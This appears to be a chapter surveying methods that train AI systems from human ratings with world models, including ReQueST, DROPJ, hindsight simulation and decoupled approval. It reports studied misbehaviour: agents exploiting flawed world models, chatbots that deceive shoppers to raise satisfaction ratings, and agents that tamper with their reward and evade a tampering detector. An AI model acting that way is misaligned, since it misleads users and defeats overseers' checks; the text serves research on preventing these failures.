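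In the navigation task, the system had to reach a goal region and avoid a trap in the upper right corner of the map. The first labelled examples showed neutral places in the lower left and good ones further up and to the right, inside the goal. The reward model extrapolated this pattern and gave even higher rewards to places further up and right, past the goal, so the first high-reward clips were in the upper right corner. The user labelled them neutral, and after a few more rounds the high-reward clips clustered inside the goal.

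Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with a system that could get human feedback only on places it had visited. That system started its training in the lower left and rarely got near the trap, so it never learned that the trap was unsafe. When they then started it from the upper right, it failed 75% of the time. ReQueST recognised every unsafe place and never entered one.

The test favoured ReQueST in several ways. A program that knew the true reward stood in for the user, so there were no judgement errors. The researchers wrote the world model for this task by hand, so there were almost no forecast errors. They also chose the two starting points to make imagined clips useful. When they tested systems from the original starting point, ReQueST did no better than asking about real behaviour. Removing only the high-reward clips didn't hurt performance in the navigation task, possibly because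 the other kinds of clip reached the same places.

In the car-racing game, where the world model was learned, the search produced clips that people could not understand, even with a high λ. The researchers had to start every clip from a real recorded situation and let it contain only what the world model predicted. A search for informative clips can therefore fail if the rater can't tell what is happening in them. Reddy and colleagues also doubt that users could meaningfully rate clips of very long and complicated tasks, such as running a public transport system.

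Having the rater score high-reward clips also only corrects the reward model's errors in predicting her ratings. After many rounds, the clips the model scores highest will be the ones she actually rates highest, including any that fool her, such as plan B's spotless floor.

### Paid raters and a cliff edge

ReQueST's first experiments had no human raters. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) hired contractors to record the behaviour and rate the clips. The system's task was to eat three apples in a simulated three-dimensional arena, which it saw through its own camera. One apple was behind a gate that opened when the system stepped on a button. In one version, the arena had no walls and the system could fall off the edge. In another, it had to avoid touching two blocks, because the distance between them determined its reward and bumping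 into them would have corrupted its training.

Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, under instructions to stay safe, and their recordings, about 10 million frames, trained the world model. One contractor rated short generated clips by drawing a curve for each with a mouse, between −1 and 1, to show how good each moment was. The curve was meant to rise as the system neared an apple and go negative close to an edge or a block. The contractor spent eight hours rating 500 clips of random behaviour, then two more hours rating 200 clips that the researchers had picked because the first reward model scored them very high or very low.

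The instructions for drawing the curves also had a flaw. Anyone following them would give the highest rating to standing next to an apple, so the best-rated plan would be to walk up to an apple and stay there. The researchers anticipated this and added a 100-point bonus whenever a high predicted reward suddenly dropped, which happens when the system eats the apple.

To choose its actions, the system predicted the outcomes of 128 random action sequences of 100 steps each, carried out the first 50 steps of the best one, and planned again. In the version with the cliff edge, it ate two of the three apples on average. Counting the contractors' falls during recording, training it involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than training a standard reinforcement-learning system, which could learn about falls only by falling. Most of the remaining accidents were the contractors', which the researchers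 had made little effort to prevent and think careful recording could reduce to nearly zero.

They also removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, including the ratings. The resulting system was about as safe as before. This makes sense because the contractors, following their instructions, marked a clip down as soon as the agent approached the edge and didn't need to see a fall.

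### Playing inside the world model

With ReQueST, the rater has to wait while the computer searches for clips. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues measured this wait in their version of the car-racing game. One clip of 50 steps took over three minutes to generate, and the 75 clips used for the best ReQueST system took four hours. Their alternative, DROPJ, has a person generate the clips by playing the game inside the world model.

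DROPJ has four steps. The developers first record 600 games, mostly careful driving with some deliberate mistakes. They train one network to compress each picture into 32 numbers and another to predict the next set of numbers from the driver's action. A person then drives with the arrow keys while the screen shows the predictions of this world model instead of the real game. Ten games of about 30 seconds are enough. In some of them the person goes off the road on purpose, which is safe because the driving is simulated.

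In the third step, the computer cuts these imagined games into clips of 20 steps and shows them in pairs. The rater says whether each clip is safe and, only if both are, which one is better. These answers become a label μ between 0 and 1:

| Rater's answer | Label μ | Reward gap that fits the label |
|---|---|---|
| Only the first clip is safe | 1 | as large as possible |
| Both safe, the first is better | 0.75 | 1.1 |
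| Both safe and equally good | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both unsafe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both safe, the second is better | 0.25 | −1.1 |
| Only the second clip is safe | 0 | as large as possible, negative |

The last column follows from how the reward model learns. Let D be the total predicted reward of the first clip minus that of the second. The model turns D into a probability that the rater prefers the first clip, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᴰ), and training adjusts the rewards until p is as close as possible to μ. A label of 0.75 fits exactly when D = log 3, or about 1.1. No finite D gives a probability of 1, so training on a label of 1 keeps pushing the two rewards apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues present this as a proof that the reward model gives priority to safety, but they show only that where the model is unsure, a safety label pushes the two rewards apart more strongly than an ordinary preference does (twice as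 strongly with these weights). This doesn't guarantee that the planner will choose a safe action.

In the last stage, the planner predicts the outcomes of 15 action sequences, such as "turn left for ten steps, then go straight for five". Most are simple manoeuvres or random combinations of them. The planner adds up the predicted rewards for each sequence, carries out the first four steps of the one with the highest total, and plans again.

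### Results on the racing tracks

In the plain racing game, a car scores 10 points for each new piece of track and loses one for each step on the grass. DROPJ never uses this score in training. For comparison, Kazantzidis and colleagues trained an ordinary reinforcement-learning system on the score. It spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training and reached an average of about 2,800 points.

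DROPJ scored higher without the safety questions, coming close to the reinforcement-learning system in some games, but with them the car slowed down for turns and almost never left the road. The differences in points and time on the grass were both statistically significant over ten test games per system. The safety questions took the rater little extra time, about 66 minutes for 500 pairs instead of 62, while the best ReQueST system needed about 102 minutes of labelling on top of the waiting. Scores were also higher when a person generated the clips than when ReQueST's search did, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.06), and time on the grass did not differ.

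The second task added potholes and other cars. The rater now named the most serious problem in each pair, and each kind of problem had a weight that set how far the label was from 0.5. Small changes in the weights changed how the car drove.

| Obstacles | Weights (ordinary preference, grass, pothole, car) | How the car drove |
|---|---|---|
| Potholes | 1, 1, 1, – | Got stuck in potholes more often and covered less track |
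| Potholes | 0.75, 1, 1, – | Safer on grass and potholes, and scored higher |
| Potholes | 0.75, 1, 0.95, – | Almost never left the road but hit more potholes |
| Potholes | 0.75, 0.95, 1, – | Avoided nearly all potholes by driving on the grass |
| Potholes and cars | 1, 1, 0.98, 0.98 | Almost never on the grass but hit more potholes and cars |
| Potholes and cars | 1, 0.98, 1, 1 | Hit no cars and very few potholes but drove on the grass more |
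| Potholes and cars | 1, 1, 1, 0.75 | Hit cars often, and the collisions pushed it into potholes |

A reward gap of 3.9 fits a label of 0.98 exactly, but no finite gap fits a label of 1, so training can keep widening it. This may be why such a small change in the label was enough to make the car drive on the grass. In the last row, lowering the weight on one danger made another more common, so setting weights by intuition is risky. With both kinds of obstacle on the road, neither using full weights throughout nor lowering the weight on ordinary preferences was clearly better.

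The ratings had to be accurate mainly on safety. When the researchers corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, DROPJ performed only a little worse. It performed much worse once more than about 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. A second rater disagreed with the first on 2% of the safety-related pairs that both answered, and on 23% of the others. The system trained on the second rater's answers drove about as well. These results come from two careful raters in a simulated game, and Kazantzidis and colleagues name a laboratory robot as a next step.

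DROPJ lacks one of ReQueST's protections. The person chooses what to drive into, and the rater never sees the clips that the trained reward model scores highest. The person's clips were more varied than ReQueST's, but the reward model could still wrongly give a high score to a situation that neither the person nor the rater had thought of driving into. Kazantzidis and colleagues mention combining the methods by running a few rounds of ReQueST's search after the person's games.

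### Errors from two models at once

In all these systems, the planner ranks plans by the score the reward model gives to the world model's forecast. Choosing the top-scoring plan favours plans that the reward model overrates and plans whose outcomes the world model predicts too favourably. If we ignore the display and judgement errors and assume that true values and both models' errors are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1, the best of 128 plans would be worth 2.59 on average with perfect models. The top-scoring plan is worth 1.83 on average if only one model makes errors and 1.50 if both do, though in the second case its average score is about 4.5.

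People's ratings can reduce only the reward model's error. An 8 is the right rating for plan C's picture, so the robot will still stack the crates even if the reward model learns that rating perfectly.

A world model's mistakes can also make the reward model less accurate. In DROPJ, the rater may skip a pair when a clip contains something impossible, such as a car melting into the road. Of the 600 pairs that both raters saw, both skipped 172, partly for this reason and partly because the choice was unclear. Skipping keeps impossible clips out of the reward model's training data, but it also leaves the reward model without labels for situations where the world model is visibly wrong. Its scores there are guesses, and a planner that picks the highest score will favour plans that happen to be scored too high. Labelling impossible clips as bad instead of skipping them would be a simple precaution,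 as long as the reward model doesn't then learn to avoid the real situations they resemble.

### Plans that exploit the world model

In the standard example, from *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a system to play a version of Doom, in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player, entirely inside a world model of the game. In early experiments, the system found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from ever shooting. In some runs it could also make fireballs vanish. Neither trick worked in the real game. Their conference paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), also describes a system that got a perfect score of 2,100 most of the time in the version of the simulator it was trained in, but did worse in the real game than a system that moved at random.

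Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation was that the system usually reaches situations far from the recordings, where the world model is wrong. Even a simple planner can find these situations. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the part of the system that learned to play was a tiny network.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines exploitation as a *value inversion*, in which the world model ranks two plans by value in the wrong order. In the bedroom example, it ranks plan C above plan A when A is actually better. Developers usually judge a world model by how accurate its predictions are or by how well systems that use it perform. Neither measure can show whether the model ranks any two plans in the wrong order, and a single such error at the top of the ranking would make a planner choose the worse plan.

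Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured how often this happens with current, publicly available world models. Instead of using human raters, their planner looked for actions whose predicted final state was closest to a picture of the goal. It used the *cross-entropy method*, which scores 300 random action sequences, keeps the best 30, scores 300 new ones similar to those, and repeats this 30 times. After every round, the researchers carried out the current best plan to see how extra search affected the real outcome.

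On a task where the system had to get through a door in a wall, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted distance to the goal kept shrinking. The final plan failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier one had solved. In every case the researchers could compare, the failing plan had the better predicted outcome. Gold scores also rose and then fell under optimisation, but here the reward was a fixed distance measure, and the world model's errors were enough to cause the pattern.

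Tian and colleagues tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that the planner had already solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8%. The researchers traced the failures on the wall task to the training data, where some recorded positions did not match the pictures. This kind of fault is easy to overlook because the forecasts still look convincing.

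### Shorter forecasts and cautious planners

One remedy is to forecast only a short way ahead. *FutureWorlds* (Wu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) explains that errors accumulate because a world model trained on real recordings has to continue from its own predictions. If each step has a 99% chance of being right and errors are never undone, a 15-step forecast is right 86% of the time and a 100-step forecast 37% of the time. Frequent replanning then corrects any errors, because each new forecast starts from the real situation.

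*Dream-MPC* (2026) describes a planner that replans at every step. On one task, making a two-jointed pendulum swing upright, predicted and real rewards differed only slightly in thirty test runs. The paper tentatively attributes this to the short planning horizon and the replanning, and notes that its world models for other tasks may be less accurate.

A planner with a short horizon can miss harm that comes later. In DROPJ's second task the planner looked 15 steps ahead, so its forecasts didn't reach obstacles further away. The raters partly compensated by preferring clips in which the car wasn't heading towards a distant obstacle, and the reward model learned from those preferences. Replanning also helps only when the system can recover from its mistake. In the bedroom, the robot can replan once the crates have fallen, but by then the owner's vase may be broken.

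Another remedy is to penalise plans when the forecast is uncertain. Developers can train several world models on the same recordings and subtract points from a plan when their forecasts differ. *Dream-MPC* recommends using a group of models as further protection. Suppose four of five models predict that plan C produces a stable stack worth 8, and one predicts a collapse worth 1. The average is 6.6 and the standard deviation 2.8, so a penalty equal to the standard deviation lowers plan C's score to 3.8, far below plan A's 7. But if the recordings contain no tall stacks, all five models might predict that this one stays up, and there would be no penalty. All five would probably also learn any errors in the recordings, such as the wrong positions in the wall task, and the penalty would miss those too.

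Unlike an ordinary picture, a forecast comes with a list of the actions that are supposed to have produced it, and Tian and colleagues used that list to check the forecast. They trained a small network on the recordings to infer the actions between two successive predicted states. The world models in their tests predict one state for every five actions, and many different sets of five lead to the same state, so the network recovers only the sum of the five. If a plan calls for a total movement of 5 units to the right but the predicted states fit a movement of 2, the mismatch of 3 worsens the plan's score.

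This *round-trip check* raised the success rate on the wall task from 39% to 76% and added at most about 3% to planning time in the tests. When the planner replanned along the way, the check raised success from 70% to 81% on a task where a robot arm moves a cube. But it only detects forecasts that don't fit the actions they were predicted from. It would probably miss the world model's mistake in plan C, because that mistake is about what the crates do after they are stacked, and the robot's movements would fit the picture of the stacked crates.

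### Checking comparisons against real outcomes

Developers can also measure how often the world model's comparisons turn out to be right. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this measure to train language models on household and science tasks in text games. At each step the language model proposes four actions. A world model predicts what the game would print after each, and another model, the *critic*, estimates the chance of finishing the task from there. The training then makes the action with the highest estimate more likely, by an amount that depends on how often earlier comparisons were right.

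To build that record, the language model plays each training task once, goes back to a random step, takes a different action there and plays on to the end. It does this three times per task. Each pair of actions from the same situation therefore has two predicted values and two real results. The researchers sort the pairs into three bins by the size of the predicted difference. For the n recent pairs in a bin, let g be the number of times the preferred action succeeded and the other failed, minus the number of times the reverse happened, divided by n. The bin's weight is

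$$w=\min\!\Big(1,\;\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{n}{n+40}\cdot\frac{g}{0.05}\Big)\Big),$$

and it is zero if the bin has fewer than 20 pairs. Suppose a bin has 60 pairs, and the preferred action was better in 14 and worse in 6. Then g is 0.13 and the formula gives 1.6, so the weight is the maximum of 1. If the preferred action was better in 10 pairs and worse in 9, the weight is 0.2 and the comparisons have little influence on the training.

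Late in training on the science tasks, the preferred action had the better real result in 84% of the pairs with the largest predicted differences, counting only pairs whose results differed. For pairs with smaller predicted differences, accuracy was close to chance. With the full method, the language model finished 52.9% of the science tasks, compared with 39.3% for a standard method with slightly less practice in the game. Tracking the accuracy of the predictions also revealed when the world model had gone out of date. In a run where the researchers stopped updating it, the largest predicted differences were right only 53% to 64% of the time late in training, compared with 88% to 93% with regular updates. The language model had changed its behaviour and was reaching situations that the old world model had not been trained on.

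The reward here was success in the game, with no human ratings. The method could also use ratings of real outcomes, but it requires actually trying the less promising action and then restarting from the same point, which is possible in a game but not in a bedroom. The record also describes whole groups of comparisons, so it can't show whether a particular forecast is false. If one plan in 10,000 exploits the world model, 60 pairs will almost certainly not include it.

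### Forecasts that are coherent and false

A rater can see that the world model is wrong when a clip shows something impossible, but many false forecasts show nothing impossible. Tian and colleagues tested whether any score could separate plans that would fail from plans that would succeed, on problems the planner had already solved once. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the predicted distance to the goal scored 0.51 and 0.55 on two tasks, and measures of how unusual the predicted states were did no better than 0.63. On the wall task, the predicted final state was as close to the recordings as a real one for all but one of the failing plans, and a person looking at the predicted picture would have seen the system at the goal.

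Gao and colleagues found that in the household game, their world model predicted the next text exactly 99.7% of the time when that text followed from what the system had already seen, but only 26% of the time when it revealed new objects, such as the contents of a cupboard. The world model still produces a sensible list of things that cupboards usually contain, and a rater reading that list can't tell that nobody has opened the cupboard yet.

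Rahtz and colleagues wanted forecasts clear enough for contractors to understand, since raters can't usefully judge a blurry clip. But a clearer clip gives raters no more evidence that its events will happen, and they may find it harder to doubt.

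## Showing raters simulated consequences before they judge

People usually rate a chatbot's advice when the conversation ends, before they have acted on it. They aren't shown a forecast of the outcome, so they make their own. For example, a user who is advised to buy a television will rate the advice highly if she expects the television to suit her, but most of what she knows about it comes from the chatbot. A system trained on such ratings can raise them by giving better advice or by making users expect more from bad advice.

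A rating given before the consequences are known is *foresight feedback*, because it rests on the rater's own prediction of what will follow. *Hindsight feedback* is a rating given after the rater has seen the consequences, real or simulated. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposed training on hindsight feedback with simulated consequences ("reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation"). After each conversation, a world model simulates what the user would do and what would result, and the rater sees this before judging. The consequences are simulated because real ones take time to arrive, and letting people suffer them just to collect a rating would be hard to justify.

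Lang and colleagues studied raters who can't see everything an AI did. Here the rater may have read the whole conversation, but she can't see its consequences because they haven't happened yet.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let s be the state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts the user doesn't know, such as a television's resolution. Let z be her state of mind at that point. Her utility is the sum of the rewards she gets from then on, with later rewards counting for less. EU(s, z) is the expected utility if the world is in state s and she acts as someone in state of mind z would. Liang and colleagues define two values:

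$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\big[EU(s,z)\big].$$

Here b(· | z) is the user's belief about the world, and P_W is the probability the world model assigns to each state. Her state of mind appears in both formulas because the advice ought to affect what she does. In the foresight value, her state of mind also affects how well she expects things to turn out.

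Suppose a user needs a television with 8K resolution. A set that has it is worth 1 to her and a set that doesn't is worth −1. The chatbot praises set B until she is 95% sure it has 8K, and she decides to buy it. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. If the world model gives B only a 10% chance of having 8K, the hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. More praise can push the foresight value towards 1, but the chatbot can raise the hindsight value only by getting her to buy a different set or none.

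This works only if the world model's estimate doesn't depend on what the chatbot said. Otherwise the simulated television might have 8K just because the chatbot said it did. When the world model is a language model, developers can prevent this by leaving the conversation out of its prompt. The rater still considers the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming chatbot might still get a somewhat higher rating.

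Liang and colleagues also prove that looking further ahead makes ratings more accurate. If a rater sees N steps of what follows each of two conversations, the difference in value that she sees is off by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma},$$

where γ is the factor by which each later step counts for less, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards per step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 9 when N = 0, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The proof assumes that the steps she sees are the ones that would really happen, so it puts no limit on the damage from a faulty simulation.

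### Training chatbots to give advice

Liang and colleagues tested the method on chatbots that recommended restaurants, online courses, and products in an online shop. Each conversation covered three options, each with a price and eight features. The chatbot had a table of all the features, some marked as not specified, while the user had to ask about them. The user had one essential requirement and, in some cases, also wanted the lowest price.

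The *true utility* of a conversation depends on what the user chooses. Choosing nothing scores 0, and choosing an option that fails the user's requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price the user paid. In one test case, television A cost $1,860 and television C cost $1,438, and both had 8K resolution. Television B cost $1,010, but the table didn't give its resolution. A user who needs 8K scores 1 for buying C and 1,438/1,860, or 0.77, for buying A.

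Training used a language model with 70 billion parameters instead of people. It played the user, simulated the outcomes and chose which of two conversations it preferred. The chatbots had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and each setting had 10,000 training comparisons. One version of each chatbot learned from comparisons made straight after the conversations, and another from comparisons made after the simulated user had found out whether the purchase met the requirement. Liang and colleagues call the second approach *partial hindsight*.

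With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily during training while true utility fell. These are the final results for the 7-billion-parameter chatbot in the shop, trained by reinforcement learning, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1:

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
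| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

A score of −0.71 is worse than the score for buying nothing. Since no purchase scores below −1, at least 71% of the simulated users must have bought something that lacked what they needed. A shop that tracked only satisfaction would still have preferred this chatbot by a wide margin. A different training method, which uses no separate reward model, gave scores of −0.51 with immediate feedback and 0.18 with hindsight.

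In the television example, a chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the user that B was the cheapest set with 8K, and the user bought it. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight recommended C. The difference also appeared outside shopping. On a test of recognising made-up answers to questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.57 before training, 0.50 after training on immediate feedback and 0.58 after training with hindsight.

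*Machine Bullshit* (2025) took a closer look at the chatbots trained on immediate feedback and found that they had become more indifferent to the truth. It used the same trained models, so it adds detail about how they changed but doesn't replicate the training.

### Shoppers who learn what they bought

In Liang and colleagues' main human study, 200 participants each shopped for one item with an 8-billion-parameter chatbot. The chatbot had been trained either on immediate feedback or with partial hindsight. Participants had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and saw a list of items with their features hidden. They could ask about the feature or the price, or make their decision, and the chatbot's replies came from a prepared set. After deciding, they rated the service from 1 to 5. Those who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirement. Everyone then rated the service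 again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

Before they learned the outcome, participants rated the two chatbots almost the same, so ordinary ratings would not have revealed which one gave better advice. Immediate ratings correlated with true utility for the hindsight-trained chatbot but showed no significant correlation for the other. The differences in later rating, true utility and regret were all very unlikely to be due to chance.

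The purchases were pretend, though, and the requirement was a single feature that the participant could check quickly. The outcomes that participants saw were also correct. The study therefore tests chatbots that had learned from simulated outcomes, but not whether people judge well when the outcomes they see are simulated. AI agents, at least, can struggle to use simulated outcomes. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) gave agents access to a world model and found that they hesitated, over-analysed and misinterpreted its predictions.

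To test whether the language model was a fair stand-in for users, Liang and colleagues had 30 people evaluate each of ten scenarios from the training data. The model's preferred shop matched the majority's in all ten, and its purchases matched people's 95% of the time. But ten scenarios is a small sample. A stand-in that agreed with the majority only 74% of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in 20.

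### Consequences that the rater never sees

Partial hindsight shows what happened after the user's choice, but not what would have happened after the others. In one case, a user wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only A was suitable, and the user bought it. A simulated outcome would show a dishwasher with adjustable racks and a satisfied customer, although the true utility is only 0.81. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training may still encourage a chatbot to hide prices. In the shop, they also tried *oracle hindsight*, which reveals everything about the options. Revealing everything is easy for a table of three televisions but much harder when the alternatives are plans that nobody carried out.

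Some consequences also take longer to appear than the period simulated in any of these experiments. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, collected ratings from eight people using chatbots in everyday life. A browser extension prompted them to rate a conversation when it ended and again when an apparently related email arrived, 44 hours later on average. Of 182 conversations, 71 had both ratings. People changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 of those 71, and lowered it in 32 of the 40.

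One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described to her, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. She would have had no reason to give the answer a low rating when she first read it.

The evidence is weak. Trust was the only one of five measures with a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and it would not be significant after the usual correction for five tests. More than two thirds of the conversations were about homework, and an email is only a rough sign that the user had acted on the advice. But the study does show how slow it is to collect ratings made with real hindsight. Eight people produced 71 pairs of ratings in two weeks, whereas Liang and colleagues used 10,000 simulated comparisons for each setting.

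People may also want different things from the same answer depending on how far ahead they look. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) studied personal questions that have no correct answer. People compared ordinary chatbot answers with answers from models trained to sound less like an oracle. The results suggest that current chatbots suit people's immediate preferences but may not suit long-term goals such as self-discovery and independent reasoning. Simulating a delivery two days later would not show raters whether an answer serves those goals.

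### Whether errors in the world model are harmless

A simulation can be wrong, but Liang and colleagues expect this to matter little because the world model's errors are independent of what the chatbot says, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. They claim that the benefit holds even if the outcomes come from the AI's own world model, and they kept this claim in the version published in July 2026. In the shop, the less accurate simulator lowered true utility only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far better than −0.71.

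The argument is right about distortion, but a chatbot can still be rewarded for an error it can't change. Suppose the world model wrongly gives set B a 90% chance of having 8K. The hindsight value of buying B is then 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. Training therefore teaches the chatbot to recommend the wrong television to people who need 8K, even though nobody has manipulated the world model.

The simulated value of option p is V(p) + e(p), where V(p) is its true value and e(p) is the forecast error. Leaving the conversation out of the world model's prompt means that e(p) doesn't depend on what the chatbot says about p. But e(p) can still differ between options, which can change their ranking. Errors that vary at random from one simulation to the next mostly average out over a long training run. The harmful errors are the ones that recur for particular options, because training or planning can find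 those options and keep choosing them.

The number of options matters too. Suppose no option meets the user's need, and the world model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly showing each one as suitable. The chance that at least one looks suitable is 14% with three options and over 99% with a hundred. Liang and colleagues always used three options, so their experiment is a mild test of what happens when a planner searches thousands of plans.

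Hindsight can even make the result worse. Suppose the bedroom's owner rates a simulated week in each room instead of a picture. During that week she discovers the mess in plan B's room and the blocked exit in plan D's, and rates both plans correctly. But plan C's crates still stay up in the simulation, so the robot carries out plan C, which is worth 1. With pictures alone, it would have carried out plan B, which is worth 3.

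Simulated worlds have errors that affect some actions more than others. *Memphis* (2026) describes a language model's simulation of a task that an AI system had attempted in a real city. Long rides almost always ran late in the simulation, and a worker's first request for an item failed more often than in the real attempt. A planner that relied on these forecasts would avoid long rides whatever the real traffic was like. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (2025) extends the idea behind hindsight training to long chains of consequences, and reports that the most common error in its simulations was causal inconsistency, meaning events that don't follow properly from one another. Such errors are especially bad for choosing between plans, because the choice depends on what each plan would cause.

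Direct evidence also shows that agents can learn to exploit a simulator. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained agents with a language model playing the user. When the simulated user's replies varied little, the agent kept scoring well with that simulator, but its performance declined in tests where other models played the user. Making the simulated user more varied reduced the problem.

When a planner writes its plans in words, its output is not fully separate from the simulation. The world model has to read the plan to predict its results, so the wording can influence the forecast. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports a somewhat reassuring experiment in which a language model wrote strategies, and a simulator turned each one into a list of actions and determined the outcome. When shown 441 pairs of plans, one successful and one not, the language model could not reliably tell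 which the scoring system would rate higher. The paper takes this as evidence that training had not simply taught the model to please the simulator.

That evidence is weaker than it may seem, because training can favour whatever scores well even if the system can't predict the score. People who checked a sample of the simulator's work found 79 of 92 judgements of its recorded actions reasonable. The other 13 suggest that it sometimes misread a plan, and a plan can benefit from a misreading that nobody intended.

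### Rating an action that the system did not take

RLHS keeps the simulated outcome separate from the advice. *Decoupled approval* separates the action a person rates from the action the system carries out. It addresses *tampering*, in which the system's actions change the rating it receives. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks how satisfied its user is. Over time it may learn to change the user's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy.

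A preview offers some protection against this. If the owner rates a plan before the robot acts, carrying out the plan can't affect a rating she has already given. But someone then has to answer before every action. Decoupled approval gives similar protection without the wait. At each step:

1. The system draws two actions independently from its current policy π, one to carry out (a) and one to ask about (k).
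2. It carries out a.
3. The rater rates k, and the system receives this rating, which the effects of a may have altered.
4. Training makes k more or less likely, depending on the rating received.

Let δ(k) be the rating that the person really gives to k, and let c be the amount that the effects of a add to it. On average, the training step is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k)\big].$$

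The gradient ∇ log π(k) is the direction that makes k more likely. We can split the last term into a product because the system drew a and k independently. The product's second factor is zero because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1, so pushes towards some actions cancel pushes away from others. Tampering therefore doesn't change the average training step.

Suppose the robot can either tidy, which the owner rates 1, or tamper with the rating system so that every rating is 10 points higher, which she rates 0. It currently does each half the time. In ordinary training, tidying earns 1 and tampering earns 10, so the robot learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the extra 10 points arrive half the time, whichever action the robot asked about. Tidying then earns 6 on average and tampering earns 5, so the robot learns to tidy.

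Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where the system collected apples and the distance between two blocks recorded its rating. The system could raise the recorded rating by moving the blocks. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the recorded rating ever differed from the real one by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score on the task |
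|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action carried out | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True reward that the system could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The system trained with a detector learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting the detector off. Decoupled approval tampered no more often than a system that had nothing to gain from tampering. Much of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. Approval covers an action's long-term effects, so the system only has to choose the best-rated action at each step and gains nothing by preparing to tamper later. Without decoupling, the system still moved the blocks when its route to the apples passed close to them, and decoupling prevented most of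 this. With another learning algorithm, decoupling lowered the tampering rate from 26% to 12%.

The experiment's approval came from a network that had learned from the true rewards, so the ratings were accurate by design. Uesato and colleagues leave open how to get ratings this good from people. A human rater has to judge an action by its eventual consequences without seeing them, and the system often never carried out that action, so her rating is again entirely foresight feedback. Decoupling doesn't correct a misleading picture either, because plan B would get its 9 whether or not the robot carried it out. A simulated outcome for the queried action could help the rater, but it would also introduce forecast errors.

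The proof also requires tampering to raise every rating by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues call an action *self-aggrandizing* if it raises only the ratings of queries about itself. Suppose the robot's tampering adds 10 points only when the robot asks about tampering. Tidying then always earns 1, while tampering earns, on average, 10 times the probability that the robot is tampering when it asks. Training favours tidying if that probability is below 10% and tampering if it is above, and it favours tampering more strongly the more often the robot tampers. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee might be possible if such actions start out rare enough, but they have not proved it. They also don't know whether a system that never tampered during training would behave the same way in new situations.

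## Rating actions instead of outcomes: approval-directed agents

With decoupled approval, a person rates a proposed action without seeing where it leads. Paul Christiano had already proposed agents that run entirely on such ratings in 2014. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* describes the proposal using a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh rarely has to rate anything because Arthur predicts his ratings.

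A goal-directed agent works differently. Write U(w) for how highly its goal ranks a possible world w, P(w | a) for its estimate of the chance that action a leads to w, and H(a) for the rating that Hugh would give to a. The two agents choose

$$\text{goal-directed: }\;\max_a \sum_w P(w\mid a)\,U(w),\qquad\quad \text{approval-directed: }\;\max_a\, \mathbb{E}\big[H(a)\big].$$

In the first formula, the agent predicts the consequences and ranks them by its goal, while in the second, consequences matter only as far as Hugh would think of them.

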